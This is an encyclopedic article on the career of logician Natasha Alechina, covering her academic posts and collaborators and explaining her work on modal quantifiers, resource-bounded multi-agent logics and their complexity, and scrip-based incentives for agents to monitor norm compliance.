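# The career and work of Natasha Alechina, logician and professor of safe AI

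## Posts, collaborators and present role

Natasha Alechina, a logician and computer scientist, is Professor of Safe and Responsible AI at the Open University of the Netherlands and an associate professor at Utrecht University. For most of her career, she has looked for ways to prove by logic that autonomous programs and robots will do what their designers want. On her Utrecht University page, she describes her research as "specification, verification and synthesis of multi-agent systems, in particular under resource constraints".

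A small warehouse can illustrate those words. Two robots, A and B, fetch goods from two aisles and bring them to a loading bay. Each robot is an agent, meaning a program or robot that chooses its own actions to reach a goal. Together they form a multi-agent system, which is several agents acting in a shared environment. The owner wants the robots never to be in the same aisle at once, because they would collide. A specification is a precise statement of such a requirement, usually written as a logical formula. Here it is "at every moment, A and B are not in the same aisle".

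Model checking automatically tests whether such a formula holds in a mathematical model of the system. Alechina and Logan's *State of the Art in Logics for Verification of Resource-Bounded Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the usual kind of model, a finite set of states joined by transitions that correspond to the agents' actions. In the warehouse, each robot is in the bay, in aisle 1 or in aisle 2. That makes nine joint states, two of which break the specification. If both robots start in the bay and their movements are unrestricted, a single step can bring them both into aisle 1, so the formula fails. Two robots that never leave the bay would satisfy the specification, so it needs a companion requirement such as "every order eventually reaches the bay".

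One remedy for the collisions is a norm, a rule of behaviour that agents can break. Suppose the rule reserves aisle 1 for A and aisle 2 for B. If both obey, only four joint states remain, and the robots never share an aisle. But B can still turn into aisle 1, so the owner must either block the move or penalise it afterwards. The abstracts of joint papers on TU Delft's *Natasha Alechina* page describe such enforcement as a way to steer individual agents towards the goals of the whole system. According to the abstracts, norms that guarantee those goals are hard to design because multi-agent systems keep changing.

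"Synthesis" means constructing a program or rule automatically from its specification, while verification checks one that already exists. The resource constraints include battery charge. Alechina and Logan point out that a robot that has to stop and recharge may miss a deadline that the team's plan assumed it would meet. The number of possible states is another difficulty. Ten robots in a warehouse with twenty aisles and a bay have more than 16 trillion joint states. In much of her work, Alechina studies how hard such checks are and when a computer can carry them out at all.

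### Posts

Alechina was in the doctoral programme of the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation at the University of Amsterdam from 1991 to 1995, according to the institute's *Natasha Alechina* page. Her thesis was on the logic of quantifiers.

She then worked at the University of Birmingham, her listed affiliation on *Syntax vs. Semantics on Finite Structures*, a 1997 paper with Yuri Gurevich of the University of Michigan. The paper is about a family of classical theorems that link the form of a logical sentence to its behaviour across different structures. Many of these theorems fail when the structures have to be finite, as they are in a computer, and Alechina and Gurevich call for research into what could replace them.

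The following year she was in Birmingham's School of Computer Science. In *Describing and Querying Semistructured Data* (1998), Alechina and de Rijke studied data with no fixed format, such as the contents of the web. Database researchers model such data as a graph with labelled edges. Alechina and de Rijke translated a query language for these graphs into first-order logic with one extra operator, for "reachable in any number of steps", and found that the queries need only part of that logic's power. Alechina's job title at Birmingham and the dates she arrived and left are unconfirmed.

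Her partnership with the computer scientist Brian Logan also dates from 1998. Logan and Alechina (1998), in *A\*, with Bounded Costs*, generalised a standard algorithm that finds the best path through a graph by minimising a single number. They replaced the number with a ranked list of soft constraints, which a solution should satisfy where it can, and tried the idea in a route planner. They showed that, under certain assumptions about the constraints, the algorithm finds the best solution whenever one exists. Alechina's paper with de Rijke puts her at Birmingham that same year, so the partnership probably began while she was there.

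Her next known post was associate professor in the School of Computer Science at the University of Nottingham. ILLC lists that job as ending on 31 October 2019 but gives no start date. One of the doctoral students on her Nottingham page finished in 2003, so she had very likely arrived by then. She started as associate professor at Utrecht on 1 November 2019.

Alechina became a full professor at the Open University (Open Universiteit in Dutch) on 1 September 2023 and remained an associate professor at Utrecht. Computable, a Dutch IT trade publication, described her as holding both posts in autumn 2024, on the occasion of her inaugural lecture, "Can we make AI safe?", which she gave in Heerlen on 1 November. Utrecht's staff page still listed her as associate professor in March 2026, and the Open University's research portal still included her profile in April 2026. Whether either post has changed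 since then is unconfirmed.

### Co-authors

Alechina seldom publishes alone. The counts below come from her page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, as updated on 2 May 2025. The page had 178 entries, or 162 without preprints and edited volumes. The same work can appear more than once, as a conference paper and again as a journal article, so the counts are a better guide to how steadily two people worked together than to how many results they obtained.

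| Co-author | Joint entries (of 178) | Without preprints and edited volumes (of 162) | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Logan | 109 | 99 | 1998–2025 |
| Mehdi Dastani | 34 | 28 | 2007–2025 |
| Heshan Du | 14 | 14 | 2012–2023 |
| Thomas Ågotnes | 13 | 12 | 2006–2022 |
| Joseph Halpern | 7 | 5 | 2016–2020 |
| Yuan Yao | 7 | 7 | 2014–2024 |
| John Thangarajah | 5 | 5 | 2020–2023 |

Logan contributed to about three in five of the entries, including at least one from every year between 2004 and 2025. Within a few years of the route planner, the pair had turned to agents with limited time and memory, and logics for such agents became their main joint subject. They also wrote about programming languages for agents, norms and, more recently, agents that learn. They continued to work together after Alechina left Nottingham, where Logan still worked in 2020. According to the University of Aberdeen's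 *Professor Brian Logan* page, he now holds a chair in computing science there, with a visiting post at Utrecht and an honorary one at Nottingham.

They have continued to publish together since the dblp update. The University of Aberdeen lists an August 2025 paper on automatically designing norms at the lowest cost and an October 2025 paper on robot-assisted surgery. A 2026 article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* is about reward machines, which are finite automata that track progress on a task and set a learning agent's rewards accordingly.

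Mehdi Dastani, a computer scientist at Utrecht, had been writing with Alechina for twelve years when she moved there. Their early papers, with Logan and John-Jules Meyer, gave a logical account of how agent programs deliberate and revise their plans. From 2012 they wrote mostly about norms, covering how to program agents that take norms into account and what to do when monitoring for breaches is imperfect. More than half of their joint publications are from 2021 or later. Many of these deal with causation and responsibility, such as how to divide responsibility among agents who have together taken too great a risk. Others deal with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards.

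Alechina and the logician Thomas Ågotnes devised a logic for reasoning about agents that are aware there are things they have never thought of, but cannot name one (a conference paper in 2007, a journal article in 2014). They also combined the logic of what groups of agents can bring about with the logic of what those agents know. Brian Logan co-wrote none of their papers, which makes this the most separate of her long collaborations.

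The seven entries with the computer scientist Joseph Halpern cover two pieces of work. Five are versions of one study, with Ian Kash and Logan, of how to reward agents for monitoring one another's compliance with norms. The other two are a conference paper and a preprint on how much responsibility and blame each member of a team bears when the team's plan fails.

Heshan Du was Alechina's doctoral student at Nottingham. They worked on matching volunteers' and official surveyors' map records of the same roads and buildings when names and positions differ slightly. They wrote logics for rough spatial relations such as "near" and "far", and with several colleagues used spatial logic to check crowd-sourced data for errors. Their later work was in pure logic. In 2019 they proved that no finite list of axioms captures a certain qualitative spatial logic of the plane, and in 2023, with four others,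 they published *A Logic of East and West*.

Yuan Yao completed his doctorate under Logan in 2018. He, Alechina and Logan study intention progression, the problem of how an agent with several goals decides which plan to advance next and which step to take. A warehouse robot, for example, may have a parcel to deliver while its battery is running low. John Thangarajah joined them for five of the papers, from 2020 to 2023. The group extended the problem to uncertain outcomes in 2020, and later to settings where the agent has to guess other agents' intentions and to goals of maintaining a condition, such as a charged battery, instead of reaching an end.

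### Students, grants and service

Alechina lists eight doctoral students on her Nottingham page, last updated in October 2013, when three of them were still working on their theses. Their topics varied widely. Graham Mackenzie, who finished in 2003, used agents to recognise drawings, and he and Alechina published a paper on classifying sketches of animals. Dmitry Shkatov wrote on modal logic, the logic of notions like necessity and possibility. His funding came from a grant called "Efficient fragments of transitive closure logic", which continued the work on reachability that Alechina had begun at Birmingham. Fahad Khan worked on temporal logic, Xiaofan Liu on the rules by which businesses run, and Hai Nguyen on how to repair a body of formal knowledge when new information contradicts it.

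Two of the eight, Mark Jago (2006) and Nguyen Hoang Nga (2011), wrote on agents with limited resources. Abdur Rakib, whom Logan and Alechina supervised but who is not on her list, also wrote on this topic. For his thesis, *Verifying requirements for resource-bounded agents* (2011), he built a tool that translates a system of rule-following agents into the input of an existing model checker, and used three case studies to test how well the method scaled to larger systems.

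Nguyen stayed on for the largest project on Alechina's Nottingham pages, Verification of Resource-Bounded Multi-Agent Systems (VRBMAS). Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funded it with two grants, and Alechina was a principal investigator. In *Verification of Resource-Bounded Multi-Agent Systems*, she stated that the aim was to develop model checking for systems in which actions both consume and produce resources. Her partner outside Nottingham was Franco Raimondi, whose award Middlesex University announced in a notice titled *New EPSRC grant*. Their joint papers came out between 2014 and 2017. By June 2024 she had moved on to a medical application. In the masterclass *Safe & Responsible AI*, Alechina and Maathuis (2024) named run-time verification (checking a system against its specification while it operates) of robot-assisted surgery among her current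 projects.

Her most visible service to the field was at AAMAS 2024, the 23rd International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, held in Auckland in May 2024. AAMAS's *Conference Organisation* page lists Alechina and Virginia Dignum of Umeå University as programme chairs, who oversee the selection of papers, and Dastani as one of two general chairs. The *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2024), published by IFAAMAS, the foundation behind the conference, reports 1,113 submissions to the main track. A committee of more than 700 reviewed 847 of them and accepted 230 as full papers and another 184 as extended abstracts. Reinforcement learning accounted for 242 of the reviewed papers, while the area covering norms, institutions and ethics accounted for 21, of which 4 per cent were accepted as full papers.

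The Open Universiteit portal also lists her as an editor of the *Journal of Logic, Language and Information*, in an entry dated January 2024. She wrote or co-wrote editorials in the journal in 2005, 2009 and 2020, but it is unconfirmed when she became an editor. She has co-edited four volumes of conference or workshop proceedings since 2018, including the AAMAS one.

At Utrecht she teaches Logics for Safe Artificial Intelligence, a course in the AI master's programme and the only course listed on her staff page there. At the Open University, she and Clara Maathuis, an assistant professor in AI and cyber security, had a new course, "AI en maatschappij" (AI and society), under way in 2024.

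## From the logic of quantifiers to agents with limited resources

### Quantifiers with a restricted range

Quantifiers are the logical symbols for "every" (∀) and "some" (∃). In ordinary first-order logic, they range over every object under discussion. In *Modal Quantifiers*, Alechina (1995) studied quantifiers that range only over objects related to the values of other variables. Dates are one of her examples. If the month is February, the day cannot be 30, and it can be 29 only in leap years. A claim about "every day" therefore covers different days depending on the month and year.

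The word "modal" comes from modal logic, where "necessarily p" means that p is true in every possible world accessible from the present one. Alechina put objects in the place of worlds. Her models contain a relation R between single objects and finite sets of objects. R(d, E) means that x may take the value d when the other variables have the values in E. The quantifier □x, her counterpart of "every", has this truth clause:

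> M, s ⊨ □xφ(x, y₁, …, yₙ) if and only if M, s[x:=d] ⊨ φ(x, y₁, …, yₙ) for every object d such that R(d, {s(y₁), …, s(yₙ)})

Here M is the model, s gives each variable its value, and s[x:=d] is s with the value of x changed to d. The y's are the free variables of □xφ, the ones that no quantifier governs.

In a small example, the domain is the numbers 1 to 4, and R links 2 and 4 to {1}, 1 and 4 to {3}, and nothing to {1, 4}. When y is 1, the ordinary statement ∀x(x > y) is false, because 1 is not greater than itself. But □x(x > y) is true, because □x ranges only over the numbers linked to {1}, which are 2 and 4, and both are greater than 1. When y is 3, □x(x > y) is false, because the range includes 1, which is not greater than 3.

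Weakening a true statement that uses ◇x, the matching version of "some", can make it false, which never happens with "some" in ordinary logic. For example, ◇x(x > y) is true when y is 1. If the formula is weakened to "x > y or z = z" and z is 4, the statement becomes false, even though z = z is always true. This happens because z is now a free variable, so x has to come from the objects linked to {1, 4}, and there are none. Alechina's most basic system allows this, but a stronger rule for substituting variables prevents it.

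One reason to accept such oddities is that they simplify the treatment of quantifiers like "for almost all". The usual definition uses a measure, which assigns sizes to sets, and requires the exceptions to have size zero. Alechina noticed that the modal operator "with probability 1" obeys a few simple axioms, and that models with nothing but an accessibility relation satisfy the same axioms. She asked whether "for almost all" could also be defined without a measure. It can, and so can every quantifier that meets two conditions. It must apply to whatever is logically valid, and it must obey an axiom called K: if □x(φ → ψ) and □xφ are true, so is □xψ.

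Alechina proved several results about the minimal logic, which places no conditions on R:

- It is decidable, so a mechanical procedure can settle whether any given formula is valid. First-order logic has no such procedure.
- It has interpolation. Whenever φ implies ψ, some formula lies between them that uses only the vocabulary they share.
- Bisimulation preserves its formulas. Two models are bisimilar if every step along R in one has a matching step in the other, and no formula of the logic can distinguish such models.

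A further theorem connects axioms with conditions on R. For example, the axiom □x□yφ → □y□xφ allows "for almost all x" and "for almost all y" to change places. It corresponds to the following condition: if y is available given z, and x is available given y and z, then x is available given z alone, and y is available given x and z. Sahlqvist's theorem in modal logic identifies a large class of axioms by their form and gives the matching condition for each. Alechina proved a version for quantifiers, which also guarantees that the axioms suffice to derive everything valid in the matching models. However, no algorithm can find such correspondences for all axioms.

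The idea of restricting a variable's range in this way came from Michiel van Lambalgen, whom Alechina thanks for supervising her work over four years. Johan van Benthem was her promotor, the professor formally responsible for a Dutch doctorate. She received the degree on 14 December 1995.

Alechina also wrote papers with both men. *Modal Quantification over Structured Domains* (van Benthem and Alechina 1997) presented the semantics as a way to bring ordinary quantification closer to modal logic. *Generalized quantification as substructural logic* (Alechina and van Lambalgen 1996) approached the subject through proofs. It kept the rules for introducing and removing a quantifier fixed and varied the rule on when one variable may replace another. A weak substitution rule gives the minimal logic, and an almost unrestricted one gives the ordinary "some".

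The thesis ends with binary quantifiers, which connect two formulas, as in "typical birds fly". Alechina had also written about them in a 1995 conference paper, "For All Typical". They are useful for default reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. In the standard example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then withdraws the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. A penguin that cannot fly contradicts "all birds fly" but not "typical birds fly".

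### Reasoners that need time and memory

In the standard logic of belief, an agent believes whatever is true in every world it considers possible. If A and "A implies B" are true in all those worlds, then so is B, and the agent believes B too. This principle has the same form as K. Applied repeatedly, it implies that the agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, a defect known as logical omniscience. For example, an agent that knew the rules of chess would know whether White has a strategy that never loses, and one that knew the product of two primes would know the primes.

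In *Logical Omniscience and the Cost of Deliberation*, Alechina and Logan (2001) addressed this problem, which they said makes the usual logics of knowledge, belief and intention "somewhat unrealistic". A real reasoner needs time to draw each conclusion and memory to store it. Suppose a robot believes A, has the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", and can apply one rule per step. The robot needs two steps to reach C, a delay that matters if C means "the battery is about to fail", but in the standard logic it believes C from the start.

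By the end of the decade the work covered teams of reasoning agents. In *Verifying time, memory and communication bounds in systems of reasoning agents* (2009), Alechina, Logan and colleagues gave a framework for agents that differ in what they know and what they can infer. A designer can use it to check whether a team still reaches its goal when the only agent with a key piece of information will commit only a limited amount of computing power or bandwidth.

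A coalition is a group of agents that choose their actions together, and a resource bound is a limit on the resources they may use. Existing logics could describe what a coalition is able to bring about, but had no natural way to state what resources it would need. Alechina, Logan and colleagues added explicit bounds to one of these logics in *A logic for coalitions with bounded resources* (2009). They were thinking mainly of agents that reason, but the framework could model any kind of action, and the later work is mostly about physical resources. *Reasoning about Resource-bounded Agents* (Alechina, 2015) mentions sensors that need energy to send messages, patrolling robots, and agents that need water to put out fires.

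### A budget for a coalition

The 2009 logic dealt with what a coalition can achieve in a single step. At AAMAS 2010, Alechina, Logan, Hoang Nga Nguyen and Abdur Rakib presented resource-bounded alternating-time temporal logic, or RB-ATL, which covers whole courses of action. Temporal logics have operators for what holds always, eventually or next. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) adds an operator for what a coalition can enforce, whatever everyone else does, and RB-ATL attaches a budget to it. For a coalition C and a bound b:

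- ⟨⟨Cᵇ⟩⟩○φ means that C can make φ true at the next step, at a cost of at most b.
- ⟨⟨Cᵇ⟩⟩□φ means that C can keep φ true forever within b. (Here □ is "always", not the quantifier of the thesis.)
- ⟨⟨Cᵇ⟩⟩φ U ψ means that C can make ψ true eventually, and keep φ true until then, within b.

A strategy specifies what the coalition does after every possible history. It stays within the bound b if the coalition's running total never exceeds b in any course of events the strategy allows.

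Suppose two warehouse robots, A and B, share a battery budget and must load a crate onto a conveyor belt. B is waiting beside the crate, and A needs 2 units of charge to reach it. Lifting the crate takes both robots, at 1 unit each. A forklift driver, who is not in the coalition, may park in the aisle, and A then spends 1 more unit going around the forklift. If the aisle is clear, 4 units are enough. But the strategy has to succeed whatever the driver does, so ⟨⟨{A,B}⁵⟩⟩ true U loaded is true, and the same formula with 4 in place of 5 is false. A alone cannot guarantee the result on any budget.

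A model checker can find the figure of 5 by working backwards. The robots need 2 units if both are at the crate, and 3 if A is stuck behind the forklift. From the starting position, A has to use 2 units and might end up behind the forklift, where 3 more are needed, so the total is 5. When actions only consume resources, every step that uses some leaves a smaller budget, so the algorithm can solve the problem for small budgets first and use those results for larger ones.

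### When actions also produce resources

The method does not work for robots that can recharge. Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources*, studied RB±ATL, in which an action that produces resources has a negative cost. A coalition can use resources it has already produced, but it cannot use more than it has and replace them later.

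Their example has two agents and two abstract resources, which we can think of as coins and tickets. In the starting state, agent 1 can spend a ticket to earn 2 coins, which takes the system to a second state. There, agent 1 can pay 5 coins to reach the goal. Alone, agent 1 needs a budget of 3 coins and 1 ticket. But in the second state, agent 2 can buy a ticket for 1 coin, which returns the system to the starting state. Together, the agents need a budget of only 1 ticket. Agent 1 earns coins four times and agent 2 buys a ticket three times, which leaves the 8 − 3 = 5 coins needed to reach the goal.

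Nothing limits how many rounds the agents may play, so there are infinitely many possible combinations of state and holdings, and a plain search might never stop. The algorithm in the 2015 report avoids this by checking for repeated states. If a path returns to an earlier state with no resource increased, the loop gained nothing and the search drops that path. If some resource has grown and none has shrunk, the agents could repeat the loop as often as they like, so the algorithm records the growing resource as infinite. After one round of the coin game, the agents are back at the start with the same ticket and an extra coin, so the algorithm records their coins as infinite.

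Some loops fit neither case because they gain one resource and lose another. Alechina and colleagues proved that the search still stops. Any endless path would eventually return to a state with at least as much of every resource as on an earlier visit, and the algorithm would detect the loop at that point. Model checking for RB±ATL is therefore decidable.

### The free idle action

The result depends on RB±ATL allowing every agent to do nothing in any state without using resources. *The virtues of idleness* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2017) examined how much this assumption matters. Runs of the system last forever, so a strategy must specify what the agents do after they reach their goal. If idling uses no resources, they can idle from then on, and the model checker only needs to find a finite plan. Without such an idle action, agents can run out of resources and get stuck, and the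 same restricted logic becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

Besides allowing free idling, the decidable logic places no budget limit on the coalition's opponents and gives agents a fresh budget whenever a formula introduces a new strategy. Dropping either of these two conditions makes the problem undecidable again, even if idling is free.

The undecidability proofs treat amounts of resources as the counters of a two-counter machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation. Such a machine must be able to tell whether a counter is at zero. An action that uses one unit can show that a counter is above zero, since an agent with nothing left cannot perform it, but no action directly shows that a counter is empty. One of the proofs solves this by adding an opponent who holds matching amounts of resources. If the first agent treats a counter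 as empty when it is not, the opponent has enough resources for a move that ruins the run. A model checker for all such systems could therefore tell whether any computer program will ever halt, which Turing proved impossible. Alechina and colleagues showed that model checking remains undecidable even if each agent has only one type of resource, provided there are one or two more agents.

They also found a useful decidable logic in which agents carry leftover resources from one strategy to the next, as long as formulas keep to a restricted "positive" form. Their example is a robot that has to get into position to send data to its base and then stay there. Moving uses 2 units of energy and sending uses 1, while charging produces 1. The environment can obstruct the robot and force it to move twice. With 5 units, the robot spends at most 4 getting into position and uses the fifth to start a cycle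 of sending and charging that it can continue forever. With 4 units, it may arrive with an empty battery and slide back to where it started. A logic with fresh budgets cannot express this difference, because the robot gets a new budget on arrival.

### The price of an answer

A decidable problem can still take far too much time or memory to solve. In 2015 the exact complexity of checking RB±ATL was unknown. Alechina and her colleagues had shown that it was at least as hard as a problem that can require exponential memory, concerning Petri nets, a standard model of processes that consume and produce tokens. In *On the complexity of resource-bounded logics*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2018) determined the exact complexity by translating the problem into one about machines with counters that may never fall below zero. The table compares this result with those for easier cases.

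| Resources | Worst-case cost of model checking |
|---|---|
| One, which actions only consume | No harder than ATL without resources |
| Several, which actions only consume | Polynomial in the size of the model and formula, exponential in the number of resources |
| One, which actions can also produce | At most polynomial memory (PSPACE) |
| A fixed number, with production | At most exponential time (EXPTIME) |
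| Any number, with production | Doubly exponential time (2EXPTIME-complete) |

"Complete" in the last row means that no algorithm can bring the worst case down to a single exponential. The doubly exponential function 2 to the power 2ⁿ is about 4 billion when n is 5 and has more than 300 digits when n is 10.

These are worst cases, and many models will be easier, but they show that the number of resource types matters most to a designer who wants to reduce the computation. Even when actions only consume resources, a budget of 100 units for each of three resources means the algorithm has about a million smaller budgets to work through, and a fourth resource raises that to about 100 million. With a single resource, such as energy, any two amounts can be compared, so the algorithm can decide a branch of the search whenever it returns to an earlier state. Alechina, Logan, Nguyen and Franco Raimondi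 published a dedicated method for the one-resource case in 2015. Alechina and colleagues also showed in 2018 that an algorithm can calculate suitable budgets, so the designer doesn't have to guess a figure and test it.

The restrictions that make the problem decidable also limit what the logic can model. Because opponents have unlimited resources, RB±ATL can overestimate what agents need. In the example of the robot and its base, 5 units are necessary if the environment can always obstruct, but 3 are enough if it has no energy to do so. The decidable logic cannot express the second case. RB±ATL also assumes that agents can see the full state of the system, which few real robots can. Finally, it lets agents idle without using resources, which suits a parked robot better than a drone, which uses charge while it hovers. A plan that works in the model may therefore leave a real drone without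 charge in mid-air.

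## Paying agents to monitor one another

RB±ATL lets a designer find out what agents can achieve, but not whether they will obey a rule they would rather break. The agents therefore have to be monitored, which takes time and computing power. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to make the agents monitor one another. A first version appeared in 2016 as a preprint, *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*.

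Their example is a website where agents post content. The norms forbid copyrighted images and abusive comments, and the operator may be fined or sued if they appear. Checking every post may cost the operator too much. It also can't rely on fining agents to cover the cost, because the system is open and an agent that owes a fine can leave and come back under another name.

The solution uses scrip, a currency that is valid only inside one system. Halpern, Kash and Eric Friedman had already studied scrip in file-sharing networks, where a user pays one token to whoever supplies a file, so users must supply files to keep downloading them. Monitoring is harder to pay for because most checks find no violations. A fee for every check would reward monitors who approved posts without reading them, so the mechanism Alechina and her colleagues designed pays monitors only for the violations they find.

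### How the tokens move

In each round, chance picks one agent to post something. A successful post is worth 1 to that agent, and checking a post costs the monitor α, a number between 0 and 1. A share b of posts break the norm by accident. Suppose that b is 0.1 and that agents volunteer as monitors while they hold fewer than k = 5 tokens. A round then goes as follows:

1. The posting agent gives one token to a random agent that holds fewer than k + 1/b tokens, which is 15 here. An agent without a token cannot post.
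2. Every other agent with fewer than 5 tokens volunteers, and chance picks one of them as the monitor.
3. If the monitor finds nothing wrong, the post goes online and the monitor earns nothing.
4. If the monitor finds a violation, the post is dropped, and a random agent with at least 1/b = 10 tokens gives the monitor 10.

On average, one check in ten earns 10 tokens and the rest earn nothing. The expected return from a check is therefore one token, which is the price of a post.

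When the agents pay one another, the total number of tokens never changes. It might seem simpler for the operator to act as a bank that collects the fees and pays the rewards. The bank would break even on average, but chance could leave too few or too many tokens in circulation. The chance of 20 checks in a row without a violation is about 12 per cent, and the bank would then have taken in 20 tokens and returned none. Agents that run short of tokens cannot post. If the monitors instead found unusually many violations, agents would have plenty of tokens and no reason to volunteer.

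Every agent is equally likely to break the norm by accident, so although taking 10 tokens from an innocent agent looks unfair, each agent pays as much in the long run as it would if violators paid for themselves. If violators did have to pay, no agent could post without having 11 tokens. Newcomers start with none, so an agent cannot spend its tokens, leave, and return under a new name with a fresh supply.

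Agents stop volunteering once they have enough tokens, because a token is useful only for a future post and they value the future less than the present. The more tokens an agent has, the longer it will take to spend the next one, but a check still takes the same effort. The best stopping point depends on how many other agents are volunteering. A sole volunteer can safely wait until it is down to its last token before volunteering again, but an agent with many rivals needs a larger reserve.

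### Accidental violations

For accidental violations, Alechina and colleagues proved that the scheme has an approximate equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating alone. However small ε is, a suitable threshold k exists if there are enough agents and they are patient enough. In this equilibrium, every post has a monitor and no bad post goes online.

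The proof depends on predicting how many agents will volunteer. When everyone uses the same threshold, each transfer of tokens is as likely as its reverse, so in the long run every allocation of tokens to agents is equally likely. Some patterns (how many agents hold no tokens, one token, and so on) correspond to far more allocations than others. If 1,000 agents share two tokens, there are 1,000 ways for one agent to hold both, but 499,500 ways for two agents to hold one each. In a large system, one pattern is so much more common than the rest that an agent can predict how many others will volunteer and work out its own best threshold. That threshold rises with the one everyone else uses, and a fixed-point theorem shows that the two are equal at some value.

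The theorem does not specify how many agents are "enough", so Alechina and colleagues ran simulations with b = 0.2, k = 5 and two tokens per agent. They measured the distance between the predicted and simulated shares of agents holding 0, 1, 2 and more tokens. It stayed below 0.005 over a million rounds with 1,000 agents, and below 0.05 with 100 agents. They also tried an extreme start, with every agent holding either no tokens or nine, and the system came close to the prediction after about five rounds per agent.

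In a variant, five agents paid one token each instead of one agent paying five. Alechina and colleagues had no proof for this version and expected the change to make no difference. Over 100 million rounds, it settled into a clearly different pattern, with more agents out of tokens, but it was just as stable and spared agents sudden large losses. All the simulated agents were programmed to follow the threshold, so the simulations support the predictions about tokens, but only the proof supports the claim that self-interested agents would choose the threshold.

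The operator must also decide how many tokens to issue. Issuing more means fewer agents miss a chance to post, but it lowers the equilibrium threshold. Once the average holding reaches the threshold, nobody volunteers, so the best supply is just short of that point.

### Deliberate violations

Now suppose that agents choose whether to break the norm, and that a bad post is worth κ to its author, where κ is greater than 1. Perfect enforcement is then impossible in equilibrium. If monitors caught every bad post, such posts would earn nothing, so every agent would post only good content. Monitors would then have no violations to find and could expect no reward, so they would stop checking. But once nobody checks, an agent does better by posting something bad.

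The remedy is to check only some of the posts, chosen at random after their authors have submitted them. The right probability of a check is 1 − 1/κ. If κ is 2, this is one half. A bad post then earns 2 half of the time and nothing the other half, an average of 1, which is what a good post earns. The agent has no reason to prefer either. (At this point both the preprint and the journal article use β first for the share of good posts and then for the share of bad ones. The slip is harmless, because the average is 1 for any mix.)

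Indifferent agents might post any amount of bad content, so the designer sets a target rate, β*, and pays monitors 1/β* tokens for each violation. These payments balance only if agents break the norm at exactly this rate. "Perversely", as Alechina and colleagues put it, the system has to encourage some violations. It does so by tracking the actual share of bad posts, β, and checking posts with probability 1 − β*/(βκ).

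With κ = 2 and a target of 10 per cent, the system checks 75 per cent of posts if the share of bad posts rises to 20 per cent. A bad post then earns only 0.5 on average, so agents post fewer of them. If the share falls to 8 per cent, the system checks 37.5 per cent of posts, and agents post more bad ones because each earns 1.25 on average. At the target, half of the bad posts go unchecked, so 5 per cent of all submissions go online in breach of the norm. The designer can set the target as low as they like, but a lower target requires a larger reward. At 1 per cent, a monitor who finds a violation is due 100 tokens, and some agent must have enough tokens to pay that.

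The value of monitoring depends on C, the harm each violation does to the system. If checking costs 0.2 and one post in ten is bad by accident, monitoring raises the total welfare of the agents and the operator when C is above 3. With deliberate violations and κ = 2, the threshold drops to about 1.1, because every post would be bad without checks.

### Collusion

An equilibrium guarantees only that no agent can gain by deviating alone, but agents in a large system may form groups. In Alechina and colleagues' design, the agents keep a public record of everyone's tokens and pick monitors and payers by a random procedure that no group can rig. Two partners might agree that one will post something bad so that the other can find it and collect 10 tokens, but they gain nothing on average because they are as likely to pay the 10 tokens as to receive them.

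The journal article adds a trick that is not in the preprint, in which a group member volunteers as monitor and approves a partner's bad post without looking at it. For a group of m among n agents, the chance that the monitor is a partner is (m − 1)/n. With 51 members among 1,000 agents, the chance is 5 per cent, which is below the 10 per cent target, so the system can compensate by checking slightly more often. With 201 members it is 20 per cent, which is too high. The solution is to require several monitors to all approve the post. With two monitors, the chance that both are partners falls to about 4 per cent.

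Malicious agents are a bigger threat than selfish ones. If two agents disagree about the public record, the system stops, so a single liar can shut it down. Alechina and colleagues suggest using known protocols for reaching agreement when some participants are dishonest. They believe the rest of the scheme would also work with malicious agents, but have no proof.

### What the scheme takes for granted

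Monitors need no supervision if violations are objective and the evidence is easy to verify. A monitor that reports a false violation cannot produce evidence and earns nothing, and one that keeps quiet about a real violation loses the reward. These assumptions suit some norms better than others. One of the paper's own examples is a norm against abusive comments, but people often disagree about whether a comment is abusive.

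In *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (2017), Alechina, Halpern and colleagues considered cases like Wikipedia, where a violation is whatever most of the community would find unacceptable. They combined tokens with peer prediction, which rewards people's reports according to how they relate to the reports of others. With this scheme, undetected violations remain rare, and monitors cannot profit by colluding.

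A harder problem is the scheme's second equilibrium, in which every agent uses a threshold of 0. Nobody monitors, everybody posts, and no agent gains by being the only one to volunteer. Alechina and colleagues reply that the operator can announce the equilibrium with monitoring and ask agents to follow it. Once enough of them do, the others have no reason to deviate. The operator can also threaten to close the system if nobody monitors, which is believable if unchecked posts would be worse for the operator than closing it. The theorems guarantee that good behaviour can last but not that it will begin, and the announcement works only if agents expect one another to follow it.

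The operator also has to know what a bad post is worth to an agent. Checking half of all posts deters an agent whose κ is 2, but an agent whose κ is 3 would average 1.5 from bad posts and would never post anything good. Alechina and colleagues say their approach can be extended to agents that differ, but they work out only the case where all are alike. The scheme also covers only norms that forbid single actions, so it could not enforce a rule about the order of steps in a transaction.

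### Designing the norms themselves

The token scheme assumes that somebody has already written a norm that monitors can check. Alechina's other papers on norms, one of which predates the scheme, address where a suitable norm comes from.

In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (2014), Alechina, Dastani and Logan studied norms that the available sensors cannot fully check. Suppose the speed limit on a stretch of ring road is 60 mph, but the camera can tell only whether a car is doing more than 70. The operator can enforce a weaker norm, "no more than 70". A car at 80 is then caught and a car at 70 is not, but no driver who keeps to the real limit is punished. The paper gives a method for constructing a norm that the camera can check and that misses as few violations as possible without punishing the innocent. The method can take exponential time. Alechina and her colleagues proved that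 the task is at least as hard as finding interpolants, the in-between formulas that also feature in her thesis, so a fast general method is unlikely.

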